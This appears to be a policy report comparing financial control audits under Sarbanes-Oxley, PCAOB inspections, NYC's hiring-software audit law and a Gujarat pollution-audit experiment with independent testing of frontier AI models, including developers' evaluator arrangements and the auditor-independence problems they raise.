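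Internal compliance costs more at larger and more complex companies. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, which GAO cites, companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million, and companies above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. Companies with one location averaged about $700,000, while those with ten or more averaged $1.6 million.

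Investors seem to have recognised the difference early. *Economic Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Zhang, 2007) examined how share prices reacted when the SEC postponed compliance for some companies longer than for others. Among small companies, with a median market value of $22 million, those with the longer delay gained 1.3% relative to the rest. That is about $286,000 for the median company, a plausible value for postponing the work. Among companies with a median value of $509 million, the gap was not statistically significant.

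Companies without revenue feel the cost most directly because they pay it out of money investors gave them for research. A representative of one exempt biotechnology company told GAO that losing the exemption would raise its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

### Whether the cost fell

Compliance was most expensive in the first years. One study in GAO's review found that audit fees rose by more than 50% when a company first became subject to 404(b) between 2004 and 2007, against about 8% at companies already covered. GAO's own figure for recent years is 13%. The samples differ, but a large fall is plausible because the PCAOB relaxed its standard in 2007 and auditors and companies had learned how to do the work. Alexander and colleagues also found that costs declined steadily with experience.

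The trend in costs since then is less clear. Protiviti's surveys show roughly flat internal costs from 2016 to 2023, and GAO found no significant change in its sample's audit fees from 2019 to 2023. But auditors, finance executives and audit committee members told GAO that costs had generally risen. One committee member said that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls at the company in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's changing demands. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently.

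One company's bill is not enough evidence to settle this, because its costs could rise sharply while the average stays flat. Auditors could also be doing more work under an unchanged standard if they expect inspectors to criticise files with too little documentation.

### Keeping a company small on purpose

A company whose publicly held shares are worth just under $75 million has a reason to stay below that threshold. The incentive is stronger because, under the current rules, a company that crosses $75 million generally has to fall below $60 million before its size exempts it again. The SEC's test uses the share price on a single day, the last of the company's second financial quarter, so managers know when their size matters.

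Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found signs that companies below the threshold were deliberately staying there. Compared with similar companies, they invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which can hold down a share price.

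If a company turns down a project worth $2 million to avoid a $200,000 audit, its shareholders lose far more than the fee, and that loss doesn't appear in any audit bill. Avoiding the audit may also distort the accounts that the law was supposed to improve, since a manager who understates profits to keep the company small is misleading investors too.

The behaviour seems to have faded at this threshold. Dharmapala (2022), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, found an unusually large number of companies just under $75 million from 2003 to 2009, but the excess had almost disappeared from 2010 to 2015. It shrank even though Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010, which should have made staying small more attractive. The most likely explanation is that the audit had become cheaper by then.

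*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) used data from 1992 to 2018 and found that companies clustered just below three size thresholds, including some that trigger rules other than Section 404. Companies stayed below the thresholds mainly by borrowing instead of issuing shares. The paper estimates from the amount of clustering that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median public company about 4% of its market value.

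Both studies could be right if avoidance faded at the $75 million threshold after 2009 but continued elsewhere. The 4% figure measures what managers will give up to avoid the rules, which may overstate the cost to shareholders, because managers may dislike scrutiny that benefits shareholders.

Companies can also stop reporting to the SEC while their shares continue to trade. In *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008) found a sharp increase in companies doing this, which they attributed largely to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Share prices fell heavily when companies stopped reporting. Compliance costs were one motive, but many of the companies were in distress or had poor prospects, and some may have stopped more to hide information than to save money.

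### Why so few exempt companies choose an audit

The SEC estimates that fewer than 6% of exempt companies voluntarily bought a control audit in 2024, and the share never exceeded about 7% between 2005 and 2011.

One reading is that the audit isn't worth its price, because managers know their own business and more than nine in ten decided against it. If a clean control opinion reassured lenders and shareholders enough to cover its cost, more companies would buy one. When GAO asked credit rating agencies, two representatives said a voluntary audit would raise their confidence in a company's reporting, while a third said it might make no difference to the rating.

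On the other reading, the audit is worth its price, but the company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. If audits make investors more willing to trust small companies in general, much of the gain goes to other companies. Managers may also turn down an audit that would help their shareholders, because it would expose the managers' mistakes.

Evidence on the cost of capital partly supports the second reading. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk and Cost of Equity* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2009) examined companies that had reported weak controls and later received a clean opinion from their auditor. The return investors demanded from them fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points. On $50 million of shares, that is about $755,000 a year, more than most estimates of what the audit costs. But these companies had alarmed investors by admitting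 a weakness, so a company that has always reported effective controls would probably gain less.

Low uptake also sustains itself. If nearly every sound company bought an audit, investors would wonder about those that didn't. When fewer than 6% do, investors can infer almost nothing from a company's lack of an audit, so managers feel no pressure to buy one. Low uptake is therefore good evidence that managers don't think an audit is worth the cost to their company, but it doesn't show much about the value of audits to investors as a whole.

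### The SEC's 2026 proposal

By the SEC's own counts, its proposal of May 2026 would make these changes:

| | Current rules | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Public float that brings in the audit | $75 million, or $700 million if revenue is below $100 million | $2 billion |
| Time as a reporting company before the audit can apply | 12 months, or up to five years for emerging growth companies | Five years |
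| How the SEC measures size | Share price on one day | Average price over ten trading days, in each of two years |
| Companies that need the audit | About 2,750 | About 1,150 |
| Their share of total public float | About 99% | About 93.5% |

The change would exempt 1,596 companies, or 58% of those now covered. Fewer would avoid an audit of their controls altogether, because some are banks that must have one under separate banking rules.

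The SEC expects the whole proposal to save companies about $1.9 billion a year. Most of that may have little to do with control audits, since the proposal would also shorten annual reports and cut disclosures about executive pay. Multiplying GAO's median fee increase by the 1,596 companies gives only about $350 million. This rough estimate is probably too low, because these companies are larger than the ones GAO studied and it leaves out staff time.

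SEC chairman Atkins (2026) argues for the change in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposals to Expand Emerging Growth Company Accommodations*. The $700 million line between large companies and others has not changed since 2005. About 52% of companies now get some relief from the full rules, and the proposal would give all of that relief to 81%. Newly listed companies, which now get lighter rules for at most five years, would get them for at least five. Atkins expects this to persuade more companies to go public and stay public. Ordinary savers could then invest in them, with more information than private companies have to disclose.

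This argument depends on compliance costs keeping companies off public markets. The number of companies filing annual reports in the United States fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024, but Ewens and colleagues found that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the decline in public companies. Other researchers point to larger companies buying smaller ones and to the growth of private investment funds. Cutting compliance costs is therefore much more certain to save companies money than to bring new listings.

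Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but told the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form. Congress meant the lighter rules for new companies to be temporary, and the proposal would make them the permanent default for most of the market. Georgiev also rejects the 93.5% figure as a measure of what investors would lose. The figure suits an investor who owns part of every company, but securities law requires each company to inform its own shareholders, and an audit of Apple doesn't protect someone whose savings are in one exempt company.

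The most damaging objection is that the five-year wait would apply to companies of any size. GE Vernova, an energy equipment maker that separated from General Electric, has a public float of $144 billion, revenue of about $38 billion and some 75,000 employees. It already has its controls audited, but the proposal would exempt it, along with GE HealthCare and Reddit, because it has reported separately for less than five years. Fixed costs cannot justify this exemption, since a few hundred thousand dollars is negligible for a company of that size. Georgiev suggests letting companies that are already classed as large keep that status, and shortening the wait for big companies that split off from others. Either change would preserve most of the relief for smaller companies.

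Section 404(c) exempts companies that are neither "accelerated" nor "large accelerated" filers. The SEC defines both terms, so it can widen this statutory exemption by changing its own definitions. Georgiev questions whether Congress meant to let the SEC go this far.

Companies could also try to stay below the proposed $2 billion threshold, as the SEC acknowledges. Averaging the share price over ten days would make manipulation harder. But a company would become subject to the audit only after two consecutive years above the threshold, so one that fell below it every second year could stay exempt indefinitely. The SEC had not adopted a final rule by the end of October 2026.

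### What it costs to test an AI model

Running tests on an AI model is cheap compared with training it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, made 21,730 test runs of nine models on nine sets of tasks for about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model. The AI Security Institute's twelve attacks with GPT-6.2 Astra on its Zero Energy network would have cost about $2,000 at the median price per run.

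Training costs thousands of times more. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the chips and energy for the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost about $40 million. They found that the cost of the largest runs was growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year and expected it to pass $1 billion by 2027.

The comparison understates the cost of testing, because computing is the cheap part. Zero Energy took five months to build before any model attacked it. Developers rarely publish what they spend on safety tests, so the following example is hypothetical. Employing twenty specialists for three months, at $400,000 a year each, would cost $2 million. That is 0.2% of a $1 billion training run, 5% of a $40 million one and 40% of a $5 million one. Fixed costs would burden small AI developers as they do small public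 companies, which is a reasonable argument for thresholds.

For smaller AI products, the only official estimates are old. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system priced at about €170,000. Checking that compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the price. The first cost estimates for Section 404 were much too low, and these may be too.

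For a frontier developer, delaying a release could cost more than paying the testers. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a week, a four-week evaluation before release would cost $40 million in lost sales, twenty times the specialists' pay in the example. The developer would then have more reason to shorten the test than to spend less on testers.

### Whether AI thresholds invite avoidance

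Few developers would hold their revenue below $500 million to escape the main duties in California and New York. Giving up $10 million in sales to save $2 million in compliance costs makes no sense. California also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer could not escape the duties there by splitting its business in two.

Computing power is easier to adjust. A developer could stop a training run at 99% of the computing threshold and lose almost nothing in performance. It could also use less computing power in training and more when the model answers questions, or train a small model to imitate a large one. California addresses part of this problem by counting later rounds of training towards the total. Europe's rules go further by letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even when it falls below the threshold.

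Outsiders would struggle to detect this kind of avoidance among AI developers. Researchers could find the cluster of companies just below $75 million because public companies report their float on the cover of the annual report. AI developers often keep their computing totals secret, and too few of them are near the threshold for a cluster to show. The EU requires a developer to notify the Commission when a model crosses its computing threshold, but a developer that claims to be just under it does not have to report anything.

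AI developers may also fall outside the rules without trying. Rising share prices push companies over a fixed dollar threshold, but better training methods can bring equally capable models under a fixed computing threshold. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about an eighth of that in three years, well below the American thresholds. Legislators would have to lower the computing threshold regularly to keep covering the same risks.

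### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that employers use to screen job applicants and candidates for promotion. The City Council passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

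The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If the software passes 40% of men and 28% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.70. Under federal guidelines on employment discrimination, a ratio below 0.80 is generally a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the software. But other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected applicant's lawyer might use the published figure as evidence.

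The weak point is deciding which tools the law covers. It applies only to software that "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, software does this only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. Suppose a retailer's software scores 1,000 applicants and its recruiters read the CVs of the top 50. The retailer may say that the score is only one of several things its recruiters consider and conclude that it needs no audit, and nobody outside the company can see how much weight the score had.

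Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested what this means for job seekers in *Null Compliance* by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some presumably used no such software, and others may have decided in good faith that theirs fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Outsiders can identify the exempt public companies that go without a control audit, because their annual reports show that they are exempt.

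City officials did little to find out which employers were breaking the law. The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They could not be sure that all 17 were violations, but the gap suggests the city did not look very hard.

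The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. The auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and 75% of them went to the wrong place. Even a working helpline would have helped little, because applicants usually learn about the software from the notice. An employer that wrongly decides it is exempt sends no notice, so its applicants are unlikely to know they have grounds to complain.

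The penalties give employers little reason to be cautious. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and later ones up to $1,500 each. Every day of use can count as a separate violation, so the total could become serious, but only if someone detects the violations. An employer could avoid the audit by writing down that its recruiters make the final decision, without having to shrink, borrow or change its software, as companies near $75 million did.

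## Who pays the tester and who checks the tester's work

A company covered by Section 404(b) chooses and pays the auditor who judges its controls. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act kept this arrangement, but it restricted what else the auditor could sell to the company and created the PCAOB to inspect the auditor's work. The inspections appear to have made control audits tougher, although auditors still gave clean opinions to most companies whose accounts were wrong. When an experiment in India changed who chose and paid pollution auditors, the auditors reported more honestly and pollution fell. AI developers mostly choose their own outside testers, and no public body inspects the testers' work.

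### What the Act changed about hiring an auditor

In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there. An audit partner who upset Enron's managers would have put both sums at risk.

The Act bars auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of accounting systems and internal auditing. They can still sell tax advice if the company's audit committee approves. That committee, made up of independent directors, now hires the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work, so a finance chief can no longer replace a difficult auditor alone. The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must leave the audit after five years. A firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

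The company still pays its auditor, and it can keep the same firm for decades as long as the firm rotates its partners. In 2011 the PCAOB considered requiring companies to change firms periodically, but it later dropped the idea.

The resulting pressure can influence the auditor's judgment without anyone lying. When the software company's auditor has to grade the flaw that let unsigned December sales through, managers will argue for a grade below material weakness, which would keep the flaw out of the annual report. In a 2015 speech, *Current Issues, Trends, and Open Questions In Audits of Internal Control*, PCAOB board member Jeanette Franzel reported hearing that auditors struggle to convince a client that a weakness is material when no misstatement has occurred. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) cites research suggesting that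 auditors who give adverse control opinions are more likely to lose the client.

A simple model separates the ways of countering this pressure. Suppose a lenient opinion is worth *B* to the audit firm because it keeps the client. If there is a probability *q* that someone discovers the leniency, and discovery costs the firm *L*, leniency pays whenever:

*B* > *q* × *L*

If a client is worth $3 million to an audit firm and the chance of discovery is 5%, leniency pays unless discovery would cost the firm more than $60 million. The limits on consulting reduced what the firm gains from leniency, and inspections raised the chance of discovery. Taking the choice of auditor away from the company would reduce that gain much further, but Congress did not try it.

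### How a PCAOB inspection works

Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies. It inspects the others at least once every three years. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) describes its inspection of one of the Big Four, the firms whose clients together make up about 80% of the US stock market by value.

Inspectors first select which audits to review. They selected 64 of KPMG's: 48 because of risk, 12 at random and 4 for a team studying particular topics, such as work the firm had sent to offshore centres. They then review parts of each audit, usually the complicated ones or those where auditors often make mistakes. They reviewed revenue in 43 of the 64 audits.

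After that, inspectors mostly work from the auditor's files, with no direct access to the company's managers or books. At the software company, an inspector would look for evidence that the auditor had tested whether the finance manager really compared each sale with a contract. If the file held only signed approval forms, the inspector could call the audit deficient even if every contract was in order. An audit is deficient when the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion, even if the opinion was right.

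The audit firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to dispute it with the board. It can also ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. The public report identifies companies only by a letter and an industry, so investors cannot tell whose audit was deficient. Criticisms of the firm's own quality control stay secret unless the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months. Companies get no such grace period under Section 404, which requires them to publish any material weakness that still exists at the end of the year.

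The inspectors found 8 of KPMG's 64 audits deficient, or 13%, and none of those eight inspections led to a restatement or a changed opinion on controls. All eight deficient audits came from the group chosen for risk. None of the 12 audits chosen at random was deficient, but a sample that small rules out only a true deficiency rate above about 22%, at 95% confidence.

### How many control audits were deficient

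In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls. Adverse opinions had been falling for years, and the SEC suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses. Franzel's speech gives the results for the Big Four:

| Year of inspection | Control audits inspected | Found deficient | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 236 | 38 | 16% |
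| 2011 | 213 | 48 | 23% |
| 2012 | 197 | 64 | 32% |
| 2013 | 211 | 76 | 36% |

By 2013, inspectors were finding that more than a third of the control audits they examined at the largest firms lacked sufficient evidence. The share across all control audits was probably lower, because inspectors mostly pick risky ones. The proportion of inspected audits with this problem had risen, but inspectors were also looking harder each year, so the rise is poor evidence that audits were getting worse. In the 2014 inspections, they found that auditors often hadn't worked out how transactions moved through a company and so chose the wrong controls to test.

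The PCAOB's *Update on Trends and Issues in Audits of Internal Control* reports that the Big Four's control audits had improved by the 2015 inspections. More recent figures combine control audits with ordinary audits of accounts, so they are not comparable with those in the table. On the combined measure, the deficiency rate across all inspected firms rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024, according to CFO Brew's *Audit quality improved in 2024* (2025).

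### Whether inspections improved the audits

If inspections work, an audit firm that inspectors criticize heavily should then find more weaknesses in its clients' controls. DeFond and Lennox tested this on 13,933 control opinions for 2010 to 2013. They compared each firm's opinions after harsher and milder inspection reports, allowing for trends that affected every firm in a given year.

Inspectors' criticism did affect auditors' opinions. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion rose from 2.0% to 5.2% as the share of an audit firm's inspected audits with control-related deficiencies rose from 2.7% (among the lowest in the sample) to 38.5% (among the highest).

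Several findings suggest that this result did not come from nervous auditors failing more clients indiscriminately. Companies whose accounts were wrong became more likely to get an adverse opinion. Criticism of audit work unrelated to controls had no such effect. Fees rose at the annually inspected firms, which suggests that auditors did more work. The published version, DeFond and Lennox (2017), reaches the same conclusion. All US firms that audit public companies face inspection, so the study could compare harsher reports with milder ones but could not compare inspection with no inspection.

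The audits improved after 2010, but from a very low base. Among Big Four clients with materially wrong accounts, the share that received an adverse control opinion fell from 19.9% in 2005 to 3.8% in 2010, then rose to 9.0% in 2013. After three years of tougher inspections, auditors were still giving clean opinions to about nine in ten of these companies. The adverse-opinion rates are below Rice and Weber's 32.4% partly because DeFond and Lennox included restatements that companies did not blame on weak controls.

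The inspectors could not have corrected those opinions one by one, because they did not conclude in any of the reports DeFond and Lennox studied that an auditor should have given an adverse opinion. They criticised how auditors had tested controls or graded weaknesses, but did not say what a better audit would have found.

### Better evidence or thicker files

Inspectors who work mainly from audit files give auditors a reason to document more. Representatives of auditors, finance executives and audit committee members told GAO that PCAOB inspections had raised more minor issues and led to more documentation. One committee member, whose auditors' hours had risen from 3,000 to 8,000, said the company had not grown in proportion. PCAOB officials said their approach to inspections had not changed.

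The officials' answer does not fit the whole period, since Franzel described a "heightened focus" on control audits beginning with the 2010 inspections. The committee member's figures start in 2012, so that change can explain them only if audit firms took years to respond. This is possible, because the criticism kept mounting until at least 2013.

Franzel thought some auditors were probably doing too much work, or the wrong kind, to avoid criticism. Some told clients that a task was necessary "because of PCAOB inspections". Others had done too little and reached the wrong opinion. Auditors replaced 33 clean control opinions for 2013 with adverse ones, several during or after an inspection. The median fee increase in 2014 was about 4% at companies with a control opinion and 3% across all companies, which does not suggest a large general increase in paperwork in those years.

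Auditors also adjust their effort when they can predict a check. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* examines audit firms' reviews of their own work. Teams can often guess which audits a review will cover, and they concentrate their effort on those. After a good rating, they return to their earlier level of effort. After a bad one, they work harder on that client's later audits, and the client's accounts improve as long as the PCAOB has not found the firm's review programme deficient. A predictable check can therefore improve the audits it covers without raising the general standard.

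### The PCAOB's results and rules in 2026

The latest inspection results look much better. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that 8% of the inspected Big Four audits were deficient in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

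CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions whether audits could have improved so quickly. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14 to 17%. Since President Trump returned to office, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. One law firm told auditors there had never been a better time to challenge inspection findings. Last year's four reports all carried the same date, but this year's were spread over nine weeks, which might mean the board was removing criticisms at the firms' request.

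The blog describes this as speculation about a confidential process. It puts the odds that the overall fall was due to chance at 1 in 14,000, but the calculation treats the audits as random samples, and the PCAOB warns that it examines a different mix each year. The rates also fell at two smaller firms, from 60% to 34% at BDO and from 48% to 33% at Grant Thornton. Either better audits or more lenient inspectors could have produced this pattern, and outsiders cannot tell which did because the draft reports are secret.

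In September the PCAOB (2026) also relaxed QC 1000, a quality control standard that the previous board had adopted in 2024. The standard takes effect on 15 December 2026 and requires audit firms to evaluate their own quality control every year and report the result, certified by senior staff, to the PCAOB, much as Section 404(a) requires company management to assess its own financial reporting controls.

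The 2024 version also had a mild equivalent of 404(b), which the board removed before it applied. It would have required each firm auditing more than 100 public companies to appoint at least one outsider to assess the judgements behind the firm's self-evaluation. Only 14 of more than 1,600 registered firms were that large in 2023, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year*.

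The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, argued that the outside reviewer would have been a weak safeguard because the audit firm would choose, pay and evaluate the reviewer, and could remove one it disliked. The reviewer might therefore prefer to protect the relationship (Ho, *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*). The same argument applies to a company and its auditor. Logothetis said an effective safeguard would need independent control over appointment and pay, which would be hard to arrange for private firms.

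Investor representatives who advise the PCAOB wanted to keep the reviewer. They considered some independent challenge critical, particularly now that private equity funds are buying into accounting firms. Board member George Botic voted for the package but doubted that cost was a serious obstacle for the five firms that each audit more than 500 companies.

Under another amendment, a firm that finds a fault in one audit now has to look for the same fault in others only if it could leave the auditor with too little evidence or the wrong conclusion. The SEC approved the changes on 2 November, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026).

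### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Researchers cannot easily test a different way of paying auditors under Section 404, because every covered company hires its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested such a change in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

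The existing system was close to pure compliance theatre. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as they would be if auditors were inventing results to satisfy the rule.

The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group went on choosing and paying its auditors. For the other, the researchers changed several things at once:

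- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent engineers to a random selection of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some firms audited plants in both groups and were more truthful under the new rules, so the result is hard to attribute to better auditors.

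Honest reporting led the plants to pollute less. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, a modest fall relative to the differences between plants. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to act against.

In terms of the earlier model, random assignment and central payment removed most of the benefit of leniency (*B*), while back-checks raised the chance of discovery (*q*). The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the plants received them together. It is still the cleanest evidence that a mandate's design can determine whether it works, because plants in both groups faced the same legal limits and the same duty to be audited, and only the auditors' incentives differed.

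The Gujarat experiment applies less well to accounting. An engineer can remeasure a chimney in an afternoon, but an audit of a company's controls takes months and depends on knowing the company. Randomly assigning auditors every year would waste much of that knowledge. US auditors also started from a better position than Gujarat's because they faced inspections and lawsuits. Changing who pays them would therefore probably help less, though nobody has measured the effect.

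AI tests are easier to repeat than either. A developer can give a second tester an exact copy of the model that the first one attacked, and rerunning the attacks costs little. The second tester should also try new attacks.

### Assurance levels and independence for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues try to prevent buyers of AI audits from mistaking a light check for a deep one. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust:

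| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| 2 | See more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
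| 4 | Rule out material deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Level 4 sets a higher standard than a financial audit, since financial auditors warn that collusion can defeat their audits. The scale would still be useful if nobody reached the top level, because readers could see from a "Level 1" label how much the auditor had to rely on the developer's information. Section 404(b) has no such levels, so two clean opinions read alike even if one auditor reperformed a control and the other mostly inspected signatures.

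The proposed independence rules go beyond Sarbanes-Oxley in some respects. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between developers and auditors in either direction. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

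A regulator could copy Gujarat's central pool by charging each developer a levy and assigning testers at random from an approved list. Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't assign auditors, but a levy on public companies provides most of the PCAOB's budget, and no company can cut that funding because it dislikes an inspection. Insurers could also pay for testing, since they lose money if a developer they insure causes harm, but they have little reason to look for disasters their policies exclude. Developers would reasonably object to random assignment if it gave their secrets to a tester who also worked for a rival, so testers would need strict security and confidentiality rules.

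Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, whose standards the government would approve. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, among other measures. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that the body's independence would need protection, because a government that can replace its board and cut its budget can weaken inspections without changing any audit rules.

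Several contributors to the paper work for organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models. Such organisations would gain work and influence from a mandate, much as accounting firms did from Section 404.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, the two leading American developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

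| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

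Anthropic's arrangement looks deeper, but OpenAI's involves more organisations. Four assessors with different methods are less likely to all miss the same problem, and a developer would find it harder to keep them all content. But an agreed scope can still exclude the area where the problem lies. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish, so METR's terms are not typical of Anthropic's outside testing.

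The right to redact could matter more than the wording suggests, as Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November assessment showed. Delays can also make a report less useful, because one that arrives two months late could describe a system that nobody uses any more.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the government officials who work inside large banks. METR's staff may have similar access, but they have less authority. A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and examiners can start proceedings that force it to change, while METR can only publish its findings.

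METR's policy has been to charge AI companies nothing for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers for the access it needs, and they can withdraw it. Shortly before the wider arrangement began, METR called Anthropic's risk report inadequate for ruling out misalignment, which is some evidence that this dependence has not stopped it from criticising developers. A legal right of access would be better protection than relying on developers to grant it.

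### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators rely on employees willing to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

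The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. A developer must be able to punish employees who handle secrets carelessly, including when they share them with an evaluator. But colleagues who saw three people lose their jobs after a dispute that, by Korbak's account, involved METR may now say less to evaluators, whatever the true reason. About a month later, OpenAI announced its embedded assessors, including METR. How much those assessors learn will depend partly on whether staff know what they are allowed to say.

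The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives financial auditors some legal help by making it unlawful for a company's officers and directors to coerce or mislead them. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company, but it does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. A mandate for outside testing could extend the protection to such reports, and could require developers to write down in advance what employees may share with testers and how.

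### Whether there are enough testers

The same few organizations keep appearing. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have staff among the contributors to the main proposal for AI audits. Nobody publishes a count of people qualified to test a frontier model, partly because there is no agreed qualification. Brundage and colleagues list growing the supply of auditors quickly, without lowering quality, among the most urgent problems.

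Staffing a mandate for only the largest developers seems manageable. If ten developers each needed a resident team of six, like METR's team at Anthropic, they would need 60 people. Few could come straight from accounting or ordinary software testing, and developers, governments and evaluators compete for the same candidates, with developers usually able to pay the most. The number of people needed would grow quickly if the mandate also required separate specialists in biology, cybersecurity and the control of AI agents, or if it covered the many companies that adapt frontier models for their own products.

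Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could share specialists through subcontracting and joint teams, and automate procedures where they can. AI systems already do some of this work, as Claude did in Anthropic's search for incidents. Human reviewers would still need to check a random sample of the results, much as engineers in Gujarat checked the auditors' work.

Even the accounting profession finds independent experts scarce for some tasks. Some audit firms told the PCAOB that they could not easily find a qualified person for the outside role in QC 1000, although only 14 firms were large enough to need one. The firms also disliked the requirement, so their difficulty may have been partly due to reluctance.

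A shortage of testers would make them harder to discipline, as well as slowing the work. Revoking a tester's accreditation is a serious threat if developers can easily hire another. If only three or four organisations can test a frontier model, removing one could leave some developers without a tester, so a regulator would hesitate to do it. Audit regulators have faced a similar problem since Arthur Andersen's collapse left four firms to audit most large companies.
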